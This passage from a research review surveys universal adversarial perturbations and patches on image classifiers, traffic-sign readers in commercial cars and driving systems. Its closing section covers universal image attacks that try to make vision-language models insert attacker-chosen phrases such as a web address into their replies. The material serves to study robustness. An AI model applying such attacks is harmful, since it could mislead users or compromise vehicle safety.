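|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network, percent | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

The decline is uneven. Accuracy drops by 17 points at the second image, changes little up to eight, and then falls steeply. (The last figure is slightly below the 23.2 percent for fully universal perturbations, probably because Park and colleagues used fixed training settings for this series and the best of several for the other.)

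Recognisable shapes become obvious only from about $K = 64$, after nearly all the decline in accuracy has happened. A new network learns very little from a perturbation shared by 32 images, and that perturbation doesn't yet look like a bird either. So there is no direct trade-off between how recognisable a perturbation is and how much a network can learn from it.

Averaging may explain why the shapes appear late. It shrinks the parts of the gradients specific to each image only gradually, to about a quarter of their length at 16 images and an eighth at 64. A faint common shape could be present in the pattern from the start and become visible only when those parts are weak enough. However, this doesn't explain why two images are enough to cause a 17-point drop.

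Dividing the size budget doesn't explain that first drop either. In the earlier comparison, per-image perturbations gave about 75 percent at both the full bound of 6.0 and half of it, 3.0, so halving the budget should not cause the drop. The budget could also be divided into two perpendicular perturbations of length 4.2, which add up to one of length 6.0, but 4.2 lies between those two bounds, so the result should still be about 75 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each image.

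The variety of the images matters much less than their number. Accuracy was 23.9 percent when Park and colleagues drew the base set from a single broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1 percent when they drew it from a single original class, such as one breed of terrier. This result fits with the CD-UAP experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues fitted a perturbation to five classes and found that it also fooled the network on the other 95.

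Park and colleagues fitted a perturbation to many altered copies of one photograph. It had visible shapes similar to those in perturbations fitted to different photographs, but fainter. The shapes therefore seem to arise because the perturbation must work on many arrangements of pixels, and altered copies of one scene can provide these.

### Which input decides the label

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), from the same group as CD-UAP, compares how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. The researchers fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits, which are the scores for each label before the network converts them into probabilities. They then calculated how closely the logits for each part correlate with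 the logits for the sum. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

They first tried the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. The network gave 445 of the sums the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96 percent of those cases the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation.

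Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation for "sea lion" to a photograph and ran the sum through VGG-19. The network's scores for the sum had a correlation close to 0 with its scores for the photograph and a much higher correlation with its scores for the perturbation, even though a person looking at the sum sees almost only the photograph. They conclude that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images behave like noise to the perturbations. Untargeted universal perturbations were also dominant, but less strongly.

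Per-image perturbations gave the opposite result. The perturbation alone correlated little with the sum and the photograph correlated more, yet the label still changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that a per-image perturbation forms the target's features only in combination with its own image. The shift test supports this, because moving the perturbation a few pixels breaks the combination. Their explanation also shows how a per-image perturbation can lack features of its own and still be useful for training, since the network in the relabelling experiment trains on the sums.

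If images are only a background, the choice of images should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting targeted perturbations to photographs from three collections other than ImageNet. On GoogLeNet, the average targeted success rate was between 58.9 and 60.0 percent for all three and for ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results. The background apparently needs the structure of a photograph, so calling the images "noise" is imprecise.

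Sun and colleagues found a related effect inside the networks. They made universal perturbations with DF-UAP, the attack from the same paper, and measured the entropy of each layer, which they interpret as the network's uncertainty about the features it has computed so far. Adding a perturbation lowered the entropy significantly, which they take to mean that the perturbation's features determine the prediction at an earlier layer than an ordinary image's features do.

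A pattern that dominates one network does not necessarily dominate another. The table gives results, in percent, for a "sea lion" perturbation that Zhang and colleagues computed for VGG-16.

| Network tested | Any change of label | Changed to "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
| VGG-19 | 83.0 | 13.7 |
| AlexNet | 53.7 | 0.03 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.3 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 36.7 | 0.01 |

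The perturbation disrupts the last three networks considerably but almost never makes them output "sea lion". Zhang and colleagues point out sea-lion-like patterns in their perturbations, but this resemblance, which a person can see on close inspection, did not help produce that label on unrelated networks.

The distinction between the two columns may also explain a disagreement about transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes universal perturbations as transferring better than per-image ones. Park and colleagues found the reverse for every target class, both on a second ResNet-18 with a different random start and on a VGG16. But they counted only images that the new network assigned to the target class, while much of the literature counts any error.

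Park and colleagues interpret poor transfer as another sign that universal perturbations contain few of the non-robust features that networks share. This makes universal perturbations similar to what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and are unrelated to features of the data. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a related experiment in which adversarial examples built not to transfer also taught new networks nothing useful. Universal perturbations teach and transfer a little, so they are not pure bugs, but they are closer to bugs than noise-like per-image perturbations, which teach and transfer more.

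### Tests with human viewers

Nobody seems to have shown people magnified universal and per-image perturbations and asked them to guess the target. The closest experiment used perturbations averaged over networks. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, attacked ten slightly noisy copies of each on 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations into one per photograph.

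Participants then saw only the averaged perturbations, magnified, and matched each to one of the 20 classes. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. After the researchers discarded the highest and lowest scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7 percent, whereas guessing would give 5 percent. Perturbations from a single network looked like noise. Menn and colleagues did not have the resources to test people on these, but the network VGG-16 classified only 5.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 56.0 percent of the averaged ones.

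This is good evidence that averaging can bring out shapes that a single perturbation hides. It doesn't show that people can name the label an exploit produces, because these attacks were untargeted and the correct answer was the class of the original photograph. The perturbation for a shark contained a shark with its brightness inverted, which lowers the contrast of the real shark. Menn and colleagues call this masking, and report that targeted attacks more often add features of the new class. Mummadi considers this kind of masking impossible for a universal perturbation, because it has no particular object to erase.

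Averaging also made the attack stronger on other networks. Menn and colleagues scaled the perturbations to the same size and tested them on four networks, which classified 81.8 percent of the clean photographs correctly. Perturbations from one network lowered this to 63.3 percent, and averaged ones lowered it to 13.2 percent. So a perturbation can become recognisable without becoming weaker, at least when it is shared across networks.

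Two earlier experiments tested whether people can perceive the label that an attack produces. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) used attacks confined to a small region, such as one corner of the image. People tried to identify the label that the machine had given, and 87 percent of them did better than chance. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gave viewers a brief glimpse of a perturbed photograph and a choice between two labels, both wrong. They chose the attacker's label more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. Both results show some overlap between what influences a network and what influences a person, but doing better than chance is a low standard. Neither experiment compared perturbations shared across many images with those made for a single image.

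### Recognisable patterns can still be serious exploits

A more recognisable exploit is not necessarily a milder one, even though labelling a bird-like pattern "bird" seems a more understandable mistake than giving the same answer to noise. The photograph under the pattern still plainly shows a truck, and the bird is so faint that people need magnification to find it.

Park and colleagues tested the idea with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. They took a universal perturbation for "bird", computed on an ordinary network, and scaled it by a range of factors. The targeted success rate rose with the perturbation's size on that network and on a second ordinary network trained separately. Neither the whole perturbation nor its most bird-like patches affected the adversarially trained network at any scale.

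That network can still be fooled by a universal perturbation computed specifically for it. Park and colleagues made one with a norm of 30.0, which also fooled the ordinary network when they scaled it down. People can recognise the faint bird, but a network trained to withstand attacks doesn't treat it as a bird, so it must be a non-robust feature. The detailed results are for a single target class, so other classes could differ.

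A pattern can also be recognisable without being visibly related to the output. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes untargeted universal perturbations for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Many of them contain building-like structures mixed with nonsensical text, although the attack targeted neither. The paper links these patterns to CLIP's training data and reports that more interpretable perturbations tend to have higher success rates.

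Other patterns fool networks without resembling any object. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures such as clouds and marble. For one type, called Perlin noise, a program assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends them into a smooth random surface $p(x,y)$. It then adds up copies of this surface at finer and finer scales and passes the sum through a sine wave, which turns it into winding bands:

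$$G(x,y) = \sin\left(2\pi\phi \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x}, \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right)\right).$$

Here $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the width of the features, $\Omega$ is the number of scales and $\phi$ controls how close together the bands are. Making the pattern requires no gradient, base set or access to the network.

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin patterns with random settings and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs under an L-infinity bound of 16. Inception v3 misclassified 57.7 percent of the photographs under the median pattern and 73.2 percent under the most effective one. It misclassified 27.0 percent under random noise of the same size, only slightly more than the 22.3 percent it got wrong without any perturbation. The most effective pattern caused errors on 86.7 percent of photographs for VGG-19 and 45.9 percent for an adversarially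 trained network.

Most of these patterns don't push the network towards any one label. For about 80 percent of the Perlin patterns, the most common resulting label covered at most 10 percent of the photographs. Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns disturb the low-level features in a network's early layers, such as edges and stripes, which the network needs to recognise every class. Some exceptions look like the object named by the label. Perlin noise often produces the label "brain coral", a coral with winding ridges, and one pattern of the other type they tested, Gabor noise, produced "window screen" for 37.8 percent of the photographs it caused the network to misclassify.

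The procedural noise results limit the third claim considerably. One noise pattern can work on most images without looking like the labels it causes, so working on many inputs does not by itself make an exploit recognisable. Park and colleagues' perturbations also had to produce a chosen label, which may be why birds and cats appear in them. The comparison is not exact, because the procedural noise had an L-infinity bound of 16, twice the bound that Park and colleagues used.

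### How different universal perturbations are from one another

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Park et al. disagree about whether a network has many different universal perturbations or variants of a few. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. inferred that the perturbations are diverse because their five for GoogLeNet had low inner products with each other, but also noted that the five visually "exhibit a similar pattern".

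An inner product compares two patterns pixel by pixel, so it can miss a similarity that is obvious to a person. Regular stripes have an inner product of zero with the same stripes shifted by a quarter of their spacing. Shifting a universal perturbation preserves much of its effect, so two perturbations with the same shapes in different places can be almost the same attack and still have an inner product near zero.

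Park and colleagues tried to get more varied perturbations by adding a penalty that pushed new perturbations for a target to produce different activity inside the network from earlier ones. The search mostly returned the same kinds of shapes in a new arrangement. They got distinct patterns only after training a network on the 60 finer classes and targeting each kind of bird separately, which produced the outline of a chicken for one target and the neck of an ostrich for another. This variety came from the extra labels, and Park and colleagues leave open whether it is possible without them.

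Researchers disagree partly because they study different attacks. A targeted search can use only what the network associates with its target, while an untargeted search can end at any of several dominant labels. Even patterns that look as different as Perlin and Gabor noise may have much the same effect. Co and colleagues found that the photographs most sensitive to one were generally the most sensitive to the other, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92.

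The differences between patterns do matter to a defender, though. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the VGG-F network on ten universal perturbations, it resisted new ones much less than it should have if all universal perturbations were interchangeable to it.

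## Patches in digital and physical trials

A patch can fail for more reasons than a full-image perturbation. Like any universal attack, it has to work in many scenes, but it may also be badly placed, face the camera at an angle, print in the wrong colours or be used against a network unknown to its maker. Each trial includes only some of these difficulties, so comparing trials gives some idea of how much of a patch's size is needed to make it work across many scenes. Only that part of the size helps to judge whether exploits are weaker when they must work on many inputs.

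### Success against patch area

Brown and colleagues measured success digitally by pasting a patch into 400 random test photographs at random positions and counting how often the classifier returned the target label. They repeated this for other patch sizes. They made one patch on a single network and another on five networks at once (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), and tested each on the networks used to make it. To measure transfer, they made a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary photograph of a toaster.

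*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that these patches had to cover about 10 percent of the image to succeed in about 90 percent of cases on known networks. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A patch that Brown and colleagues disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign had to cover about 35 percent for a similar result.

The photograph of a toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the patches. Karmon and colleagues observe that the patches look somewhat like their targets, but this likeness can't fully explain why they work, because the photograph looks more like a toaster than the patch does. The patch must contain something else that the network associates with the label.

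Success can rise steeply over a narrow range of patch sizes. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) reports a test on object detectors, which locate and label every object in a scene. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, about 2 percent of the image, succeeded at most half the time. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8 percent, the success rate was above 90 percent, and larger patches added little. The test scored each patch against a plain white one in the same place, to account for objects that the patch merely covered up. It used only eight images, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but with a curve this steep, two attacks can look equally good or very different depending on the patch size used to compare them.

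### The one-pixel comparison

The one-pixel attack that Brown and colleagues compared with their patch had to work on only one image, and its task was easier in several other ways. The choice of data exaggerates the contrast further. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed the label of most images, 68 percent, only on a version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. One pixel was enough for 23 to 35 percent of images in the original CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and for 16 percent of ImageNet photographs.

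The one-pixel attack needs only the probabilities that the network outputs, although Brown and colleagues also describe it as white-box, meaning that the attacker can use the network's weights and gradients. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which starts from 400 random choices of pixel and colour, combines them into new candidates, and keeps each one that does better than the candidate it came from. Having less information should make an attack harder, so the attacker's access to the network cannot explain why the one-pixel attack is smaller.

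### Adding one demand at a time

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) allows a better comparison because it uses the same kind of search throughout, and the results in the table all come from one network, a VGG with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The paper attacked ImageNet networks by random search. The program makes a random change to the attacked pixels or their location, checks the network's scores, and keeps the change if the loss improves.

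| What the attack must do | Pixels changed | Share of image, percent | Success, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause any error on one image, with scattered pixels | 50 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Cause any error on one image, with a solid patch | 400 | 0.8 | 87.8 |
| Produce a chosen label on one image, with a solid patch | 1,600 | 3.2 | 72.7 |
| Produce a chosen label on new images, at random positions | 2,500 | 5.0 | 70.8 |

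(The first success rate also counts images that the network got wrong before the attack.)

The number of pixels rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last. Requiring a solid square multiplies the number by 8, and requiring a chosen label multiplies it by 4, even though the success rate also drops at both steps. Requiring one patch to work on many images and in many positions multiplies it by only about 1.6, at nearly the same success rate. By this measure, the shape and label requirements account for most of the increase.

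The factor of 1.6 is a rough estimate. Croce and colleagues chose the patch sizes in advance, so none of them is the smallest that would work. They also let the search set the position of each single-image patch, and allowed up to 100,000 queries to the network for a shared patch, compared with 50,000 for a single-image one. The random search is also much weaker than an attack that used the network's gradients, which succeeded on 99.4 percent of images with single-image patches of the same 1,600 pixels. An attacker with gradients could therefore probably use a smaller single-image patch, and the true factor could be larger or smaller than 1.6, depending on how much gradients help with a shared patch.

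The factor of roughly five to forty for full-image perturbations measures how far pixel values had to move, not how much area the attack covers, so it is not directly comparable.

### Movable and fixed patches of the same size

Karmon and colleagues kept the size constant instead. Their patches were squares of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered about 2 percent of each 299 by 299 image. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its gradients. In the first experiment, each patch had to work on only one image, at one position near a corner. In the second, a patch had to work on many images and positions. They fitted it to 100 photographs, choosing a new photograph and position at every step, and then tested it in the bottom right corner of 100 other photographs.

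For the comparison below, they let pixel values go beyond the range of a real image. They liken this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

| Result, percent of attempts | Patch for one image and position | Movable patch on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90 percent confidence | 79 | 43 |
| Target label ranked first | 91 | 89 |
| Any label except the original | 98 | 100 |

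Sharing a patch barely changes how often it produces the target label here, but it nearly halves the share of attempts that reach high confidence. The 2-point difference in targeted success could easily be chance, because the first experiment had only about 100 attempts. Both kinds of patch may also be close to their maximum success rate at this size, as with the perturbations that fooled VGG-16 on 98 percent of images. The gap might be larger with a smaller patch.

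The single-image patches were also much more fragile. Moving one by a single pixel made the network return the original label with high confidence. A patch moved to another photograph also failed, unless Karmon and colleagues copied a border of the surrounding picture along with it. Such a patch evidently works in combination with the pixels next to it. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that single-image perturbations over the whole picture depend on exact alignment. A shared patch can't rely on its surroundings.

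With ordinary pixel values, the movable patches produced the target label in 74 percent of attempts, and did so with at least 90 percent confidence in 28 percent of attempts. Karmon and colleagues do not report the same figures for single-image patches, so the two kinds can be compared only using pixel values that no printer or screen could reproduce.

These averages conceal large differences between targets. With a patch targeting "baseball", the network usually gave that class a probability above 90 percent, but it seldom gave "volcano" more than 25 percent with a patch targeting that class. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with distinctive local detail than one defined by its overall shape. The background also matters. On photographs of academic gowns, none of the 14 movable patches raised its target's average probability above 18 percent.

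Larger patches seem to lose very little effectiveness when one patch must work on many images. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used patches that covered 8.2 percent of the image. On a network with 20 labels, patches fitted to individual images produced the target label 94 percent of the time. Universal patches succeeded on 93 to 100 percent of new images, depending on the target, and averaged 99 percent.

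A shared patch can't be better than the best individual ones. The individual patches had a harder task here, because Subramanya and colleagues aimed each one at the label the network rated least likely for that image, while they aimed the universal patches at each of the 20 labels in turn. In most of their experiments the patch also stayed in one corner, whereas Brown's patches had to work in varying positions. Still, at this size one pattern worked on almost every photograph.

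### Whether the patch outshines the scene

Brown and colleagues attribute the success of patches to the way people train classifiers. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network has to learn which object is the most prominent. A patch could exploit this by being more prominent to the network than any real object. They therefore expected an object detector, which labels each part of a scene separately, to report a toaster where the patch was and still recognise everything else.

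Karmon and colleagues dispute that the network's error comes from the patch's salience. They used gradient steps on 2,800 photographs with movable patches to find the pixel changes that would best correct the network's answer, then located the 42 by 42 window with the most change. If salience caused the error, one might expect this window to lie on the patch. It overlapped the patch in 0.1 to 5.4 percent of cases, depending on the method, compared with about 2.7 percent expected for a randomly placed window.

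Subramanya and colleagues obtained a seemingly opposite result with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that support a given label. For ordinary single-image patches on VGG19, 76 percent of the heatmap for the target label lay on the patch, which covered 8.2 percent of the picture. The figure was 62 percent on ResNet-34 and 71 percent on DenseNet-121.

Both results can be correct because the two methods measure different things. Grad-CAM highlights what currently supports the wrong label, while the test by Karmon and colleagues searches for the easiest way to remove the error. If small changes do little to weaken a patch, the easiest correction may be to strengthen the real object elsewhere in the photograph. A network's output can therefore depend heavily on a patch even when the easiest correction lies outside it.

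Heatmaps are not a dependable measure of salience either. The universal patch for "bus" succeeded on 92.6 percent of images, even though 0.0 percent of the heatmap fell on it. Subramanya and colleagues also trained patches to avoid showing up in the heatmap. These produced the target label on 78 percent of images, with only 7 percent of the heatmap on the patch. The patch was the only change to each image, so it must have caused the error, whatever the heatmap highlighted.

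The comparison with a photograph of a real toaster remains the most direct evidence for the salience view. At the same size, the patch affects the network's answer more than the photograph does. This supports the modest claim that a patch can give stronger evidence for a label than a natural object can, but it does not show that the network ignores the rest of the scene.

### Unfamiliar networks

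A patch loses far more of its effect on a new network than on a new photograph. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten patches, each with a different target label, and fitted each one to AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet at once. Each patch was 50 by 50 pixels, the same size as the shared patches of Croce and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues pasted their patches into 5,000 new photographs, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, and tested them on 127 networks.

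The table gives averages for three groups of three networks, in percent.

| Networks | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary networks not used to make them | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 |

The photographs were new for all three groups, so the drop from 43 to 7 percent comes from the change of network, not from sharing a patch across images. The 43 percent is itself well below the 71 percent that Croce and colleagues reached on one network, probably because each of these patches had to work on three networks and under rotation. Pintor and colleagues also fitted each patch to only 20 photographs, so a better search might have found more effective patches.

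Patches reduce accuracy on networks they were not fitted to much more than their targeted success would suggest. On adversarially trained networks, they almost never produce their target label, but accuracy still falls by about 15 points. Some of that loss must come from the patch covering part of the object. Pintor and colleagues found that fitted patches reduced accuracy more than random ones, so the fitted patches do more than cover part of the object.

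Croce and colleagues also found that patches transferred poorly between networks. Patches they made on a ResNet with two gradient methods produced the target label on VGG in only 3.3 and 1.3 percent of cases. Their own search method, run directly on VGG, reached 71 percent with patches of the same size. A shared patch therefore loses the most reliability when the attacker cannot test it on the network under attack, and a single-image patch would have the same problem.

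### Printed patches

Brown and colleagues printed a toaster patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97 percent confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99 percent confidence with it. This shows that a patch can still work after being printed and photographed, but the demonstration covers only a few scenes and gives no success rate. VGG16 was also one of the five networks they had used to make the patch.

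Brown and colleagues advise readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. When they tried it on Demitasse, a commercial image-recognition app, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted the patch for the colours a printer can produce, so printing, as well as the unfamiliar network, could explain why the app did not respond to a smaller patch.

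Athalye and colleagues had already shown that an altered object can fool a classifier from many angles. One of their printed objects was a plastic turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle. The change to the turtle's surface was fairly subtle, but it only had to work on that turtle.

Fitting a pattern to the physical world still weakens the attack in other ways. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that patches designed only for maximum effect are hard to print or unreliable in real viewing conditions. Makers therefore add requirements, such as smooth areas of colour that a camera can pick up at a distance, and these invariably reduce the patch's effect. The paper adds that researchers usually test patches in the real world on a small scale and without measuring success, as was the case with the toaster sticker.

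### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Traffic signs have become the main test of physical patches against systems whose details the attacker does not know. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, a method for designing stickers that make a network misclassify a stop sign. These stickers must work at many distances and angles, but only on one kind of sign, so they are much less universal than a patch that can be placed on any table to make a classifier report a toaster.

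*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving conditions. But success on one car is weak evidence that the attack would work on others, and later tests on commercial vehicles also tended to use a single model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent models from leading US car brands. They used RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, all of which can produce stickers that hide a sign from the car. They reproduced the methods themselves because none of the original teams had released its code. They designed the stickers using two public object detectors and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They then drove the cars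 past the signs at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits. Wang and colleagues tested these five car-sign pairs with three methods and two detectors, trying each of the 30 combinations three times. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | On the kind of model used to design it, as reproduced | On other research models, as first reported | On commercial cars |
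|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5 | 18.9 | 10 |
| SIB | 84.5 | 46.1 | 10 |
| FTE | 98.7 | 89.8 | 0 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time and two succeeded every time. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader. One used RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate in earlier research, while FTE, which had the highest, never worked. How well a patch transfers between research models therefore seems a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular product. Three tries per combination are too few to rule out moderate success rates, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three tries one time in eight.

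Wang and colleagues found one reason it may be hard to hide a sign from a car. Three of the four cars they tested stored a sign after detecting it for only one second. A minute later, they still responded to it when they reached its location, even though the researchers had removed it. A sticker therefore has to fool the system for as long as the sign is recognisable, because one correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign.

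Suppose a car has ten independent chances to read a sign. A sticker that hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time hides it all ten times with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. At 0.5 each time, the probability is about 0.1 percent. The same memory helps a sticker that makes the system see a sign that isn't there, because that sticker needs to succeed only once. At 0.5 each time, it succeeds at least once in 99.9 percent of cases. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so these numbers exaggerate the effect. Even so, Wang and colleagues calculate that some hiding attacks with success rates of about 50 to 90 percent by earlier measures would succeed 6.6 percent of the time or less once memory is taken into account.

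Memory does not fully explain their road results, though. One car had no such memory, yet all six combinations failed against it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did have it. Differences between the commercial systems and the public detectors must also matter, perhaps more.

The car's memory shows that a shared exploit's reliability depends on how the system uses its outputs. An attack that succeeds on 90 percent of separate images is very reliable if one error is enough, but quite unreliable if it must cause an error every time.

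### Driving systems in 2026

Recent trials have moved from classifiers to systems that steer a vehicle directly from camera images. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that shows a driving system a series of patches for left, straight and right. In the physical trial, the researchers displayed the patches on a phone screen in front of a test vehicle that was supposed to drive straight ahead. In one of the two environments, the patch for "right" turned the steering by 10.0 degrees on average, while the patch for "straight" left it at 0.2 degrees. The vehicle completed the whole series of manoeuvres every time in both environments.

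The researchers had designed the patches to withstand blur and changes in brightness, contrast and size. The patches' success shows that a patch can stay reliable as lighting and camera quality vary, if its maker allows for that variation. But the trial covered only two environments, so it provides little evidence of how much effectiveness a patch loses when it must work everywhere.

*Off the Rails* (2026) more directly compares a patch for one scene with a patch for many scenes. It attacks four systems that plan a car's path, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM dataset. A patch fitted to a single recording succeeded on all four systems. When one patch had to work across all recordings, it barely affected the system GTRS-Dense, lowering its driving score by at most 3.3 percent. The paper attributes this to the constraint of sharing one patch, because digital perturbations easily mislead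 the same system.

The contrast between attacking one recording and attacking all of them supports this explanation better than the digital attacks do, since a digital perturbation differs from a patch in many other ways. It is one of the clearest cases in which a patch fails because it must work on many inputs. However, in the single-recording test, a patch with a random texture also scored 100 percent on one of the systems, although it did not change the collision rate. The measure of success must therefore be quite easy to satisfy, which could explain some of the apparent difference between one recording and many.

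### Why patches are so conspicuous

A large, brightly coloured patch is visible mainly because its maker has given up trying to hide it, not because an exploit must be obvious to work in many scenes. Brown and colleagues did this deliberately, pointing out that many systems run without anyone checking each input and that a person who notices a patch may take it for a piece of art. The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues are also plainly visible, although they work on only one image. A universal perturbation spread over the whole picture, however, works on most images and is hard to see.

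Printing and photography also push patches towards bold, simple forms, because a camera loses fine detail. Even a patch that had to fool a network in only one room would need such forms. The 3D-printed turtle shows that a pattern can work from many viewpoints without being very conspicuous, at least when the attacker controls the object's whole surface. A sticker has to fool the network while covering only a small part of the scene.

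Sharing a patch across many images seems to increase the area it needs, by a factor of about 1.6 in the experiments of Croce and colleagues. The effect on its appearance is less clear. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes and the overall shape of the target in their movable patches, some of which look like small versions of the target, but they do not say whether their single-image patches look any different. An attacker who can paint anything inside a square might include parts of the target even for a single photograph, so the likeness is weak evidence that sharing makes exploits recognisable.

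## Universal attacks on models that read images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt, such as a question about the image, and replies in text. An exploit for such a model may have to work whatever the user asks, whatever else is in the picture, and perhaps on several models. Each of these requirements can weaken the exploit, and experiments so far suggest that some weaken it much more than others.

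Success is also harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier, because the model can write any text. An attack may change the reply without producing the content the attacker chose. Changing the reply corresponds roughly to an untargeted attack, and producing the chosen content to a targeted one.

### Disruption without delivery

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured disruption and delivery separately on the same replies. Liu and Lao chose seven short phrases, such as a web address and an advertising slogan, and made universal images meant to make a model output each phrase whatever the question. They converted each universal image into a faint perturbation, with an L-infinity bound of 16, and added it to seven ordinary pictures. Four small open models answered 15 questions about each picture, with and without the perturbation, which gave 6,615 pairs of replies.

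The perturbation disrupted 66.4 percent of the pairs, by a measure that compares the wording of the two replies. Only 50 pairs, or 0.756 percent, showed any trace of the attacker's content. Most of the 50 contained only loose associations, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the attacker's phrase was about a rigged election. In two cases, the model reproduced the attacker's web address nearly verbatim in a reply about a screenshot of computer code.

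The 66.4 percent is an average that describes none of the four models.

| Model | Pairs | Wording disrupted, percent | Substantial change according to the judge, percent | Any trace of the attacker's content, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

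BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs, so the average is about two thirds. Liu and Lao fitted their images to groups of two, three and four models, and disruption rose with group size, from 50.0 to 66.2 to 74.7 percent. They tested each image only on the models in its own group, and every group contained BLIP-2, so the rise mostly reflects BLIP-2's shrinking share of the group.

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may be robust because it compresses each image heavily before passing it to the language model. But they mention in their appendix that BLIP-2 repeats the question for both clean and perturbed images, so its replies can't show whether it is robust.

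The rates near 100 percent on the other models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a tiny change early in a long reply can alter the wording of everything after it. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed every time, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2 percent of pairs. Liu and Lao report no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the disruption comes from the fitted pattern.

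The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Lao calibrated it against a "human labeller" that was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two mostly agreed, but DeepSeek missed two of the three partial deliveries that Claude had marked and two of the six weak ones. If it missed the same proportions across all pairs, the true count would be about 100 pairs (1.5 percent) instead of 50. That estimate rests on nine cases and assumes Claude was right, but delivery would have to be many times more common than this to be nearly as common as disruption.

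Liu and Lao also conclude that delivery is concentrated in screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would not look out of place. This seems true of the clearest cases. But when the weak cases are included, the delivery rates are nearly equal, at 0.77 percent for the four screenshots and documents and 0.74 percent for the three photographs.

### Where the chosen phrase gets lost

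The conversion from universal image to faint perturbation loses much of the phrase, so the 0.756 percent cannot be attributed solely to the difficulty of making one exploit work on many inputs. It uses a general-purpose network that summarises the image and generates noise from the summary, and nobody trained the network to preserve particular words. Liu and Lao found replies that mention an "account number" where the attacker wanted "card number", as one would expect if the conversion preserves the general topic but not the exact wording. They give no delivery rate for the universal images before conversion or for perturbations fitted to a single picture and question.

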